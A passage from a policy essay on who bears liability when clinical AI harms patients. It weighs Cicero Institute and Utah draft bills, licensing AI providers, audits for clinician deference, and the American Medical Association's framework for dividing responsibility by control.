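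Audits can look for deference across many cases. The Cicero Institute's model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), has a useful mechanism for a different problem. The bill presumes that an AI provider is unlawfully steering patients if it sends them to affiliated businesses much more often than a regional average or another suitable benchmark. The provider can rebut this with evidence of a good reason, such as lower cost.

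A regulator could adapt this to AI-recommended denials. Suppose an insurer's reviewers uphold 98% of them, while independent reviewers who can't see the AI's recommendation would deny only 70% of the same requests. The law could presume that the insurer's reviewers are deferring to the AI. The insurer should be able to rebut this presumption using its reviewers' locked first judgments, because they might just be stricter than the independent reviewers.

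An audit alone doesn't help patients whose care the insurer has already refused. The regulator could order a fresh review of every AI-recommended denial from the audited period, by clinicians who can't see the original recommendation. That would be expensive, but patients would get a new decision without anyone having to establish who made the first one.

### Liability for whoever controls the software

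Utah's draft law would let patients sue over software that acts before a clinician reviews its output, without having to show whose judgment led to the harm. Anyone who controls such software would count as a health care provider and could face a malpractice claim. Nonalgorithmic explains that this group includes the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to deploy, configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and an agreement like Doctronic's couldn't waive this liability.

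The patient would still have to prove malpractice, but she wouldn't have to separate the developer's share of the blame from the hospital's before getting paid. Hospitals would probably object that they could pay for a developer's mistake merely because they configured the product and have more money. Some might stop using helpful software or demand that developers promise to reimburse them.

The lawsuit, too, could begin with a dispute over who made the decision. If a physician clicked "approve" on the order, the hospital would argue that the special liability doesn't apply. The patient would then need the same logs and caseload figures as before to show that the click wasn't meaningful review.

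When a clinician acts on a wrong AI output, the draft presumes that she met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient can rebut the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption seems fair to an oncologist whose screen hid the original orders, but oddly, it makes her safer from a lawsuit the less the software shows her. Hospitals and developers don't get this protection, so they would have some reason to show her more.

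### Licensing AI as a provider

A bill proposed by the Cicero Institute, a policy group, would go further and license companies to provide care through AI. If a patient reasonably relied on such a service, the company would owe the patient professional duties and could face civil liability. The company would also have to carry malpractice insurance suited to its specialty and number of patients. Lawmakers introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

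This makes clear who is responsible when software diagnoses or prescribes on its own. It helps less with the cases that are hardest to investigate. Software that only advises clinicians on critical or time-sensitive conditions needs a license if people reasonably rely on it as a substitute for independent judgment. The state would therefore have to find out whether clinicians defer to a tool that drafts sepsis treatment plans before it could tell whether the company needs a license. The bill also excludes software used only to process claims, so it would probably do little for patients like Lokken.

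Its record-keeping rules also have gaps. A company must keep a snapshot of each version of its algorithm for two years so that auditors can replay a decision, but it must keep insurance for the state's full malpractice filing period plus one year. The snapshot could therefore be deleted while a patient can still sue. Snapshots also don't have to include inaccessible components from other companies, such as a general-purpose language model, even though one of these may have produced the answer.

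Nonalgorithmic objects that a physician's license binds a person who can explain a choice, whereas the bill's license binds a company, and the bill shields the company's medical director from automatic liability for the AI's outputs. The bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering for companies in its trial period, except in cases such as gross negligence. If the state doesn't decide on an application within the deadline, usually 90 days, the company gets a temporary license by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. The bill's supporters argue that shortages of clinicians already harm patients and that delay is harmful too. That is a good reason to set a deadline, but a weaker reason to issue a license when the regulator misses it.

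### Dividing responsibility by control

The American Medical Association took a different position in October 2026. In its framework for AI that performs clinical functions, "licensure" means authorizing a system for a defined task, and expressly does not mean licensing it to practice medicine. The association's liability brief, released on October 29, would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for design, health systems for how they deploy the software, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise.

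Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association argues physicians shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control. The association has an interest in that conclusion because it represents physicians, but the principle is sound. A hospital that gives an oncologist 20 seconds per plan should not be able to blame her alone for missing an error.

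Each party can blame the others. In the oncologist's case, the developer may say that the hospital never tested the summary tool, the hospital may say that the oncologist should have opened the original orders, and the oncologist may say that she had no time. A court would have to examine all three claims while the patient waited for compensation. Utah's approach would avoid that wait by letting the patient collect from any one party and leaving the parties to divide the bill afterwards. But the draft applies this approach only to software that acts before review, and the oncologist approved the plan before anyone gave the drug.
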